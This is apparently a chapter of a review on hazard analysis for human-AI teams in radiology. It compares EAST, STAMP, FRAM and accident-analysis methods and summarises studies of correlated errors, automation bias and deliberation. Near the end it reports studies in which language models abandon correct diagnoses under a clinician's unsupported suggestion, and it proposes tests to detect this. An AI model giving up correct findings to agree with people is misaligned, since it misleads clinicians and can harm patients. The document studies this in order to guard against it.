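For the radiology case, the task network runs from measuring the spot to choosing the follow-up, ordering the scan and booking the appointment. The social network has four agents and six one-way links. The scanner sends images to the radiologist and the AI system, these two exchange messages, and each can send an order to the booking clerk. In the information network, slice thickness is linked to growth, because nobody can judge one without the other, and growth is linked to the follow-up interval.

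The analyst then combines the three by marking each piece of information with the agents that have it and the tasks that use it.

| Information | Agents that have it | Tasks that use it |
|---|---|---|
| Slice thickness | Scanner, radiologist | Measure the spot |
| Growth since last year | Radiologist, AI system | Measure the spot, choose the follow-up |
| Irregular edge | Radiologist, AI system | Choose the follow-up |
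| Old infection | Radiologist | Choose the follow-up |
| Follow-up interval | Radiologist, AI system, clerk | Choose the follow-up, order the scan, book the appointment |
| Who has the case | Radiologist, AI system | Order the scan |

The table makes some gaps easy to see. For instance, the system helps to choose the follow-up but has no information about the old infection. A task can also belong to several agents, so EAST can represent the choice of follow-up as joint work without naming an owner.

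These networks represent authority less well, because a link shows that information passes but not whether anyone may act on it. The last row partly makes up for this by recording what each party believes about who has the case, which is enough to show that the two beliefs might differ.

### Counting links

EAST borrows its measures from social network analysis. These are among the most common:

- *Density* is the number of links divided by the number there could be. Four agents could have twelve one-way links, so the radiology network's density is 6/12, or 0.5.
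- *Emission* and *reception* are the numbers of links leaving and entering a node.
- *Sociometric status* adds those two numbers and divides by the number of other nodes. The radiologist and the AI system both score 4/3, or 1.33, while the scanner and the clerk score 0.67.
- *Betweenness* reflects how often a node lies on the shortest path between two others.
- *Closeness* is the inverse of a node's total distance from all the others.

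The last three all measure centrality, meaning how prominent a node is in the network. An analyst can use them to decide which parts of a large system to examine first.

In the radiology network, the radiologist and the AI system score the same on every measure, although no order goes out during the day without her signature. The scores also depend on where the analyst sets the network's boundary. If the analyst added a family doctor who writes to the radiologist, the radiologist's status would be 1.25 and the AI system's would be 1, even though the two would still work together in the same way.

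### Breaking a link

The broken-links version of EAST uses this description to assess risk. The analyst takes each link in the social and task networks, looks up what information it should carry, and asks what would happen if each item failed to arrive. Stanton and Harvey do not break the links in the information network, because a failure to communicate information is a failure of the agent or task that should have passed it on.

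Suppose the analyst breaks the link from the radiologist to the AI system. Four of the resulting entries might be:

| Information that does not arrive | Resulting risk | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Slice thickness | The system keeps a claim about growth that the scans cannot support, and the patient has a needless biopsy | Send the thickness from the scanner's file |
| Old infection | The system takes the irregular edge of a scar as a sign of cancer | Give the system the relevant notes |
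| Follow-up interval | The system orders the night scan for the wrong date | Record the agreed interval in the case file |
| Who has the case | The system orders a scan in a case that the radiologist has reserved | Confirm each reservation on her screen |

The procedure is easy to follow and makes the analyst consider items they might otherwise leave out. The old infection is an example, because an analyst who began with the system's commands would have less reason to think about the patient's notes.

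But the procedure only removes information. When the radiologist misremembers the slice thickness, the link works and the item arrives, but the item is false. An analyst could easily improve the procedure by adding a column for information that arrives but is wrong, though someone would still have to work out how the system could detect the error.

The remedies also tend to add communication. If the hospital has the radiologist and the system each record a first reading before they exchange information, the missing link between them protects the patient, but a table of broken links would list only its harms.

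### A jet that imitates a missile

Stanton and Harvey tried the method on an exercise in which the Royal Navy flies Hawk jets low over the sea to imitate missiles, so that ships' gunners and radar operators can practise. The Hawk has no radar altimeter to measure its height accurately, which makes very low flying dangerous. After one aircraft struck the sea in 2000, the Navy raised the minimum height and later raised it again as less experienced pilots joined the programme.

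The researchers interviewed one expert twice, read official documents and drew networks with seven agents, ten tasks and 25 pieces of information. They then broke 19 social links and 12 task links in these networks and identified 137 risks. Sixteen of these risks come from the two links between the pilot and the duty holder, the officer accountable for risks to life. One is that the duty holder never hears about near misses. The expert confirmed that pilots differ in what they think is worth reporting.

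Stanton and Harvey put most stress on their finding that risk can move around a system. A higher minimum height protects the pilots, but the jet then no longer flies like a sea-skimming missile, so the ship's crew is trained less well and is in more danger in a real attack. The broken task links do express this important side effect. However, Stanton and Harvey already describe it in their account of the exercise, before they break any links, so it is doubtful that the method discovered it.

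The total of 137 is also hard to interpret. Many entries are close to restatements of the broken link. For example, if the risk is that pilots do not know the boundaries for reporting risks, the remedy is to make the boundaries clear to them. Stanton and Harvey did not analyse the exercise with a second method for comparison. The analysis also breaks one link at a time, whereas accidents often need several things to go wrong together. They suggest breaking several links at once in future work, but 31 links would give 465 pairs to consider, even before looking at the separate pieces of information.

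### One robot, three models

In their study of an industrial robot, Adriaensen and colleagues modelled the same machine with STAMP, FRAM and EAST. The machine is a heavy-duty arm on a mobile base, and it works next to people without a fence. A demonstrator existed, but the researchers had only a press release, a video and technical documents, so they invented a plausible scenario and the rules for how the base moves:

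- Between jobs, the base drives itself.
- While an operator uses the arm to pick up or release an object, the base stays locked.
- While an operator drills a row of holes in a concrete structure, the base follows sideways but must not drive towards the structure.

The operator drills with their back to the robot, holding a drill that hangs from the arm above their head. If the base rolled forward, they would not see it. The rule that applies depends on whether collaboration mode is on, whether the operator has both hands on the handles, and whether the drill is armed.

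For STAMP, the researchers drew two control structures with the operator at the top. These showed that gripping the handles both moves the arm and sends a signal to the controller that decides how the base behaves, so an operator can change the robot's mode without realising it. The researchers also concluded that the safety controller would stop the base if drilling dust covered the safety sensor. They left the STPA hazard analysis to a separate paper, so this part of the comparison tests only the control structure diagrams.

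The FRAM model had 23 functions in four groups: commands, sensing, mode management and physical outcomes. Guiding the arm by hand belonged to two groups because it both moves the arm and commands the base. Variation in how the operator did this could affect every other group within two steps. The model also traced the effect of the dust from the sensor to the locking of the base, and included obstacles such as an object left over from an earlier job.

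For EAST, the researchers grouped pieces of information into six tasks and calculated which tasks were most central. Mode management ranked highest in total links (10), outgoing links (5), betweenness and closeness, so a wrong mode could disturb many other tasks. Handling the arm had the most incoming links (9), and drilling had 8. Since a person does much of both, the researchers suggest that such figures could be used to identify when an operator may receive too much at once. They left out density because it would mean little in so small a model. They also ranked the tasks by eigenvector centrality, which is higher for a task whose neighbours are well connected. The printed values contradict that ranking, so the measure is best ignored.

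The modes stood out in all three models. Adriaensen and colleagues recommend making the current mode obvious to operators and teaching them how their own actions change it. The advice is sensible, but the agreement between the models is weak support for it, because the same researchers wrote the mode rules before drawing anything and then modelled their own scenario three times. They did not observe operators or consult outside experts.

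A control structure separates commands from feedback and helps analysts identify safety constraints. FRAM distinguishes preconditions from resources, but EAST does not, because all its links represent the passing of information. EAST produces numerical results, which the other two do not in their basic forms.

Adriaensen and colleagues conclude that the methods complement one another. They prefer STAMP for early design, when engineers are still choosing controllers, and FRAM or EAST for describing systems already in use. They also propose using data from EAST's interviews and observations in the other methods, and checking the FRAM and EAST models against the control structure. These conclusions are reasonable, but they rest on one team's demonstration, which does not show that three models reveal more hazards than one model would if the analysts spent three times as long on it.

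### How far analysts agree

Finding out which method works best takes several analysts per method and an outside standard to check their results against. A method is *reliable* if different analysts get the same results with it, or if one analyst gets the same results twice. It is *valid* if its results match the outside standard.

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) reports one of the more thorough attempts. Thirty safety practitioners analysed the death of a pedestrian struck by an automated Uber car in Arizona in 2018. Each used three methods, then did it all again four weeks later:

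- AcciMap arranges the causes of an accident on levels, from the people and equipment involved up to government, and links them with arrows.
- STAMP-CAST, the accident investigation counterpart of STPA, assigns causes to failures of control or feedback.
- AcciNet assigns causes to a network of tasks, much like the one in EAST.

The researchers calculated a hit rate, the share of entries in one analysis that another analysis also contained. They considered a rate above 0.8 acceptable.

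| Method | Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | Different analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| STAMP-CAST | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| AcciNet | 0.55 | 0.42 |

Different analysts agreed significantly more when using STAMP-CAST, though their agreement was still well short of 0.8. Oddly, they agreed with each other slightly more than single analysts agreed with themselves across attempts. This may be because the comparison between analysts used only ten of the thirty, all with at least five years' experience, and only their second attempts.

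The study has limited relevance to finding hazards, because participants were given lists of causes to put in the right place and did not have to find any themselves. The STAMP-CAST list had 17 causes, against 37 for AcciMap and 35 for AcciNet, and came with a finished control structure. Some of STAMP-CAST's advantage may therefore come from an easier exercise. Most participants were also new to the methods, with a short training session and half an hour's practice on each.

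The same paper summarises two earlier studies that found similar problems. Goncalves Filho and others compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*. Analysts using STAMP-CAST agreed on 65% of the causes and those using AcciMap on 38%, but the overlap between the two methods was as low as 8%. In a healthcare study by Igene and others, three teams used AcciMap on the same case and drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links.

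Low overlap between methods might mean that each finds real causes the other misses, which would support combining them. It might also mean that much of what each finds depends on the analyst. Overlap alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so validity studies matter more.

### How far they are right

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, compared practitioners' analyses with experts' analyses of the same accident. For all three methods in the table above, the practitioners' results correlated only weakly to moderately with the experts'. The researchers call for more evidence before anyone uses such methods with confidence.

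Methods that predict risks have had similar results. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack et al., 2022) compared STPA, FRAM, broken-links EAST and Net-HARMS, a related method for finding risks across networks of tasks, in an imaginary workplace where people do hazardous manual work. STPA matched a benchmark analysis best overall, with the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But only one analyst applied each method, so the result could reflect differences between the analysts rather than the methods.

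Adriaensen and colleagues cite another test, which used groups of analysts to compare STPA, Net-HARMS and the broken-links version of EAST. STPA produced the most risks, but a longer list is useful only if the extra risks are real. All three methods had weak to moderate reliability and validity, with no statistically significant differences between them.

Working in groups may help more than changing methods. In *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, individuals using Net-HARMS did poorly against an expert analysis, but the results improved significantly when the researchers pooled each group's answers. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that pooling unreliable analyses also collects false alarms. A team could reduce this problem by giving more weight to risks that several members found separately, as long as it did not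 discard a serious risk because only one person had noticed it.

All of these standards can differ from the truth. An expert benchmark contains only the hazards that the experts thought of, so if a participant finds a real danger they missed, it counts as a false alarm. A stronger test is to analyse a system that has had an accident without knowing about the accident, as in the comparisons that STPA's supporters report, but none of these studies used it.

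There is even less evidence about how much effort each method takes. The Uber study allowed an hour for each analysis, so its 180 hours of work can't be used to tell which method is quickest. Stanton and Harvey describe breaking links as very straightforward, and their two interviews took less work than recording and transcribing a crew's conversations. They also acknowledge that relying on interviews made the networks less detailed, and that practitioners often lack the time and training for such methods.

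The Uber car is the clearest case of an AI system in these tests. The comparison of STPA and FRAM on a coding agent also involved an AI system, but the same team used both methods. Neither case involved a person and a machine settling a question by exchanging reasons. To test the methods on the reading room, researchers would need a benchmark that includes bad arguments as well as missing messages. The experts who wrote it would first have to agree which of the radiologist's objections should have changed the system's assessment.

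## Modelling the exchange of reasons and the joint verdict

An analyst can use the methods described so far to record who acts, what each task needs and where information goes, but not to judge whether the radiologist and the AI system decide better together than either would alone. Other researchers have studied this question with probability theory, experiments and formal rules for argument. A hazard analyst can use their work to find causes of bad joint verdicts that the diagrams leave out.

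### When both parties miss the same hazard

A benchmark study of laboratory safety judged current AI models unsafe to deploy because none identified more than 70% of hazards. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) objects that this treats the AI as if it worked alone. If a researcher catches 80% of hazards and an AI catches 70%, and their errors are independent, together they miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. A tired researcher who catches half the hazards would miss 15% with the AI's help instead of 50%.

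These figures are projected from assumed accuracies, not measured. They hold only if the two parties' errors are independent and whatever one party catches is not dropped before somebody acts on it. They also leave out false alarms, which Radpour regards as mere friction. In the radiology case, a false alarm can lead to a needless biopsy, so a pair that followed up every suspicion could miss fewer cancers but harm more healthy patients.

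If the two parties' misses have a correlation of *r*, the share of hazards that both miss is 0.06 + 0.183*r*, where 0.183 is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7. At *r* = 0.5, both miss about 15% of hazards, two and a half times the 6% they would both miss if their misses were independent.

Radpour accepts that correlated errors are the most dangerous kind, but expects an advisory system's errors to be largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. This is believable for lapses caused by tiredness, which does not affect software, but less so for a faint spot that is hard for anyone to see, or for a system trained on scans labelled by radiologists, which may have learned their mistakes.

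### How far human and AI errors coincide

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) compares people's forecasts with those of language models. The correlation between their errors was 0.963 on questions about future events and 0.216 on the results of 43 social science experiments. Byun and Wilder then tried prompts meant to make the model's errors differ from people's. Telling the model to reason against the obvious answer reduced the correlation for future events to 0.498, but telling it to predict and correct human mistakes raised that correlation to 0.995. Only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task produced a negative correlation.

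A surprising event can make every forecast err in the same direction, so these figures do not carry over to judging spots on a scan. Byun and Wilder give a more general mathematical analysis of a person who does not know how good an AI's signal is and wants to be certain of gaining from it. Let δ be the smallest covariance the AI's signal might have with the truth, and γ the largest covariance the person's and the AI's errors might have. In their basic model, the person can be certain of a gain only if γ is less than δ multiplied by the share of noise in the person's own signal. An excellent radiologist's signal has little noise, so even a small covariance between her errors and the AI's can remove the guarantee.

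Evidence closer to clinical practice comes from *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, in which an AI was the first reader and a human the second. The human missed 45 cancers. The AI also missed 32 of these. It correctly flagged the other 13, but the human dismissed the flags. These counts cover only the human's misses, so they do not give a correlation between the two readers' errors, but they show that a pair can fail either because both readers miss a cancer or because the second reader dismisses a correct flag.

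*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (2025) compared cancers that the AI missed with cancers that people missed. Masses made up about 41% of each group, but calcifications (small calcium deposits) made up 27% of the human misses and 18% of the AI's. The AI and the human readers therefore had partly different weaknesses, as a hospital would want with a second reader.

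A correlation can be calculated for the study in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 46 physicians each answered 16 multiple-choice questions about skin disease, for 736 answers in all. They first answered alone. They then saw the answer of CORA, an assistant built on a language model, and passages it cited from medical texts. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

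The physicians were initially wrong in 215 cases and CORA in 92. Both were wrong in 44 cases, compared with about 27 expected if their errors were independent, which gives a correlation of about 0.15. This is low enough for a second opinion to be valuable, but the errors should not be treated as independent.

People may also overestimate how much evidence an agreement provides. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this as correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's agreement as independent confirmation and counts shared evidence twice. If the radiologist and the system both misjudge a spot because the patient moved during the scan, their agreement should reassure her very little.

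### Correct findings that do not survive

If the two parties' errors are independent, exactly one party catches the hazard in 38% of cases. Conversation matters most in these cases, because the party that is right may persuade the other or give way. The table shows what would happen if the party that is right gave way in a quarter of them. The figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real pair.

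| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Exactly one catches | Total missed after persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 38% | 15.5% |
| 0.25 | 10.6% | 28.8% | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 15.2% | 19.7% | 20.1% |

In the bottom row, the pair misses as many hazards as the person would alone. Together, the two problems can cancel the benefit of a second opinion even when neither is extreme.

In Chanda and colleagues' study, either the physician or CORA, but not both, was right at first in 219 cases, and the final answer was wrong in 78 of these (36%). Physicians kept their own wrong answer in 61 of those 78 and gave up a correct one in 17. Seeing CORA's answer reduced the physicians' error rate from 29% when they worked alone to 17%, but always copying it would have reduced the rate to 12.5%.

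The cited passages strongly influenced who gave way. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians who saw no support for CORA's answer in the passages kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a passage supported CORA kept theirs in only 8 of 23. A passage could be about the right disease without establishing the answer. These groups are small, and the researchers did not vary the support experimentally, so the size of the effect is uncertain. CORA also ran on Llama-4 Scout, far from the strongest model available. A better model would give fewer wrong answers, but physicians might question those answers less.

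Radiologists can also follow bad advice that comes with no argument. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated, and a real product that made so many errors might soon lose its users' trust.

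Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable 23% of the time, down from 63%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63%. The study had only nine readers, so it does not establish that experts are immune to automation bias.

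A radiologist can also interpret an image correctly and still choose the wrong action. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), trainees in breast imaging received some misleading risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. A hospital that checked only whether its radiologists recognised suspicious spots would miss these errors.

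People's opinions can also sway a model towards a right or wrong answer, much as they sway other people. *ROUNDS* (2026) tested seven language models on 1,035 medical cases by giving them the clinical evidence over several turns and then an incorrect diagnosis attributed to a clinician or a layperson. Models often abandoned a correct diagnosis without receiving new clinical evidence, and many adopted the suggested disease. In another test, the models became more accurate as more clinicians on a panel of five supported the right answer.

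*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined such exchanges in simulated conversations, including ones where the model was right and the clinician wrong. Together with *ROUNDS*, it supports treating the radiologist's mistake about slice thickness as a realistic cause of harm. Neither measures how often this happens in hospitals, because neither studied clinicians working with the model to decide a patient's care.

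### Do pairs beat their better member?

The meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that human-AI pairs performed, on average, 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Most of the systems it covered were older than today's language models.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated their analysis for generative AI, combining 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Among the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. Stronger AI has not removed this gap, at least in the systems tested in published experiments.

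Results varied greatly between experiments. Pairs came closer to beating their better member when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. Dividing the work may avoid some of the losses that come from argument, but the researchers did not test causes, and other features of those experiments could explain the result. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples themselves. They recommend larger independent audits.

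Trials with physicians show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. In a second trial by the same lead researcher, GPT-4 improved decisions about patient care, but physicians using it took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and others, physicians did better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion first or second, but physician-AI pairs were not clearly better than the AI alone.

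Averages like these can hide the failures that matter for safety. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) derives conditions under which a pair outperforms both of its members. These conditions depend on how well each party can recognise and correct the other's errors. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) distinguishes between exchanges in which the person gives up a correct answer and those in which the AI fails to help the person recover one they missed. Designers can limit each failure separately. For the radiologist, the first would be giving up a correct suspicion of cancer, and the second would be sending a patient home because the system never pointed out the spot.

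### The competence shadow

AI can also influence the hazard analysis itself. Carlucci and colleagues, for instance, had a language model draft hundreds of loss scenarios for their STPA. Siddique (2026) warns in *The Competence Shadow* that a plausible draft may narrow what engineers go on to consider. The paper presents a theory of how AI assistance affects safety engineers but does not measure the effects.

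Siddique describes four ways in which an AI-written draft makes reviewers less able to find hazards that the AI missed. The draft influences which kinds of failure seem relevant. Engineers spend their time checking what it contains instead of looking for what it omits. They doubt hazards that they found but the AI did not. Managers see how quickly the draft appeared and allow less time for the analysis. The theory assumes that these effects multiply. With Siddique's illustrative values, a reviewer keeps 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 10%, of their normal ability to find a hazard that the AI missed.

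The effect depends on how people and AI share the work, for which Siddique gives four structures:

- *Serial dependency*: the AI drafts the analysis and people review it.
- *Independent analysis*: people and the AI work separately, and a lead analyst then combines their findings.
- *Tool augmentation*: people do all the safety reasoning and the AI handles formatting and similar tasks.
- *Human-initiated exploration*: a person completes an analysis and then asks the AI what is missing.

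The table shows Siddique's calculations for an engineer who finds 85% of hazards alone and an AI that finds 65%.

| Structure | Calculation | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency, one reviewer | 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.101 × 0.85 | 68% |
| Independent analysis, three people | 1 − 0.3 × 0.4 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 | 88% |
| Tool augmentation | 0.85 × (1 − 0.03 × 0.5) | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 | 90% |

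In the first row, the reviewer adds only three percentage points to the AI's 65%. The second row includes a 12% chance that everyone shares a blind spot. The third includes a small allowance for safety reasoning that slips into the tasks given to the AI. In the last, the AI finds some of the hazards the person missed, but the person's analysis limits where it looks, and the person accepts only 70% of its suggestions.

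Siddique also derives a minimum accuracy for the AI, below which reviewing its draft is worse than having the engineer work alone. The paper puts this minimum at 74% for the example, but its formula gives about 84%. The correct figure strengthens the warning, since the AI would have to be almost as accurate as the engineer for the review to be worthwhile.

The comparison between the first two rows is uneven because it sets one reviewer against three analysts. With three reviewers, serial dependency would reach 73%. With one analyst, the formula for independent analysis gives 84%, below the 85% that the analyst finds alone. That cannot be right, because adding the AI's findings to the analyst's should never remove any. The formula's allowance for shared blind spots is evidently inconsistent with the engineer's assumed accuracy.

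Siddique chose plausible values for the strengths of the four mechanisms and calls for experiments to measure them. The trial by Everett and others gives some reason for caution, because physicians improved even when the AI gave its opinion first. However, diagnosing a described patient is a narrower task than listing everything that could go wrong with a system, so a draft may do more harm in hazard analysis.

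The theory still gives the hospital another reason to have the radiologist record her own reading first. But Siddique's formulas mostly add findings together, and do not describe two parties who start with independent readings and then abandon a correct one because of their argument.

### Giving the argument a structure

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, designed an AI that could argue and change its position. They tested it on predicting whether a university would admit an applicant. First, the person and the AI each estimate how much every feature, such as grades or recommendation letters, raises or lowers the chance of admission. The system shows where their estimates differ, they discuss the differences, and either can then revise an estimate. A statistical model supplies the AI's estimates and evidence, while a language model conducts the conversation.

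This structure represents much of what an arrow labelled "reasons" leaves out. In the radiology case, growth and the irregular edge would be separate features. The radiologist's objection about slice thickness would reduce the weight given to growth but not to the edge, and a record of the changes would show which argument led to the three-month scan.

The AI revises its figure with a formula. Let *U* be its uncertainty and *S* the strength of the person's argument, both between 0 and 1:

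New figure = [(1 − *U*) × AI's figure + *S* × person's figure] ÷ (1 − *U* + *S*)

If the radiology system worked this way, it might count growth as adding 30 percentage points to the case for a biopsy, while the radiologist counted it as adding nothing. With an uncertainty of 0.2 and an argument strength of 0.8, the system would lower its figure to 15 points. A weaker argument, rated 0.4, would lower it only to 20.

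A language model rates the argument on nine criteria, including clarity, logic, evidence and credibility. None of these requires the model to check the scanner's file, so a false statement about slice thickness could score well if it were clear and confident. The formula also never moves the AI's figure away from the person's, however bad the argument is. An analyst can identify both weaknesses from the design, before anyone uses the system.

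Ma and colleagues tested their system with 153 people, who worked with the deliberating AI, with an AI that explained its recommendation but did not discuss it, or without AI. The researchers chose applicants whom people and the AI judged correctly only about half the time. People who deliberated with the AI were right in 60% of cases, compared with 52% for those who only saw explanations. They followed the AI's wrong recommendations less often (47% compared with 65%) and rejected its correct ones about as often as the explanation group.

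The deliberating group did not do significantly better than people working alone, so its clearest advantage was over people given a worse kind of AI assistance. Each person judged only four applicants, and the language model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old. A current model would probably produce more fluent arguments, which could help people notice their own mistakes or make them more likely to accept the model's.

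Formal dialogue theory covers a wider range of moves. *The Eightfold Way of Deliberation Dialogue* (2007), by Peter McBurney, David Hitchcock and Simon Parsons, models conversations about what to do in eight stages: open, inform, propose, consider, revise, recommend, confirm and close. Participants can put forward goals, constraints and facts as well as actions. They can also state preferences, ask each other for justification and retract what they have said.

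Several of these moves have no symbol of their own in a control structure. The radiologist requests a justification when she asks how the system measured the growth, and the system later retracts its claim. Their change of aim belongs to the "revise" stage. Separating "recommend" from "confirm" also helps to interpret her parting remark, "three months, then", because she has accepted a recommendation but nobody has confirmed what will happen next.

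The rules of a dialogue, like the contracts between pilot and copilot, govern the moves but not whether the claims made in them are true, so they would allow the mistake about slice thickness. The moves are therefore most useful in hazard analysis as prompts. For each move, an analyst can ask what would happen if a party left it out, made it too early or made it without good grounds.

### From experiments to loss scenarios

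In step four of STPA, the analyst needs plausible causes for an unsafe action, and the experiments provide several. The scenarios and constraints in the table apply these findings to the radiology case and were not proposed in the studies.

| Finding | Loss scenario | Possible constraint |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer with apparently supportive sources persuades physicians | The system cites guidance on lung scars that does not apply to irregular edges, and the radiologist drops a correct suspicion of cancer | The system must show which claim about this patient each source supports |
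| Models abandon correct diagnoses without new evidence | The radiologist says a colleague thinks the spot is a scar, and the system withdraws its warning | The system must not withdraw a finding unless it can record new evidence or an error in the old evidence |
| Readers categorise an image correctly but follow bad advice on management | The radiologist recognises a suspicious spot but accepts a follow-up date that is too late | She must record her own choice of follow-up before she sees the system's |
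| Human and AI errors partly coincide | Both overlook a faint spot, and she takes their agreement as confirmation | The hospital must test the system on cancers that its radiologists missed |

The analyst still uses a control structure to find the order that could harm the patient, and uses the table to explain how two parties could agree on that order. In STPA terms, each finding explains why a process model changed wrongly or failed to change.

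The analysis should not include the percentages from the experiments unless the hospital has reason to think they apply. Dratsch and colleagues chose how often their simulated system was wrong, and CORA answered examination questions. STPA is used to identify how harm could occur, not how often, so it is enough that the mechanism is real and could operate in the reading room.

A hospital can measure its own rates by storing both first readings, the final verdict and the patient's eventual diagnosis. Comparing these records shows how often both parties miss the same cancer at first, and how often the final verdict is wrong even though at least one first reading was correct. Cancers are uncommon and may take months to confirm, so the data will accumulate slowly.

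The hospital can test the system's response to objections much sooner, using old scans with known outcomes. Testers would tell the system, in the same words each time, that the earlier scan used thicker slices, when this is true for only half the scans. A system that withdraws its growth claim in 90% of the true cases and 10% of the false ones is checking the objection. If it withdraws the claim in 90% of both, it is agreeing with the radiologist without checking.
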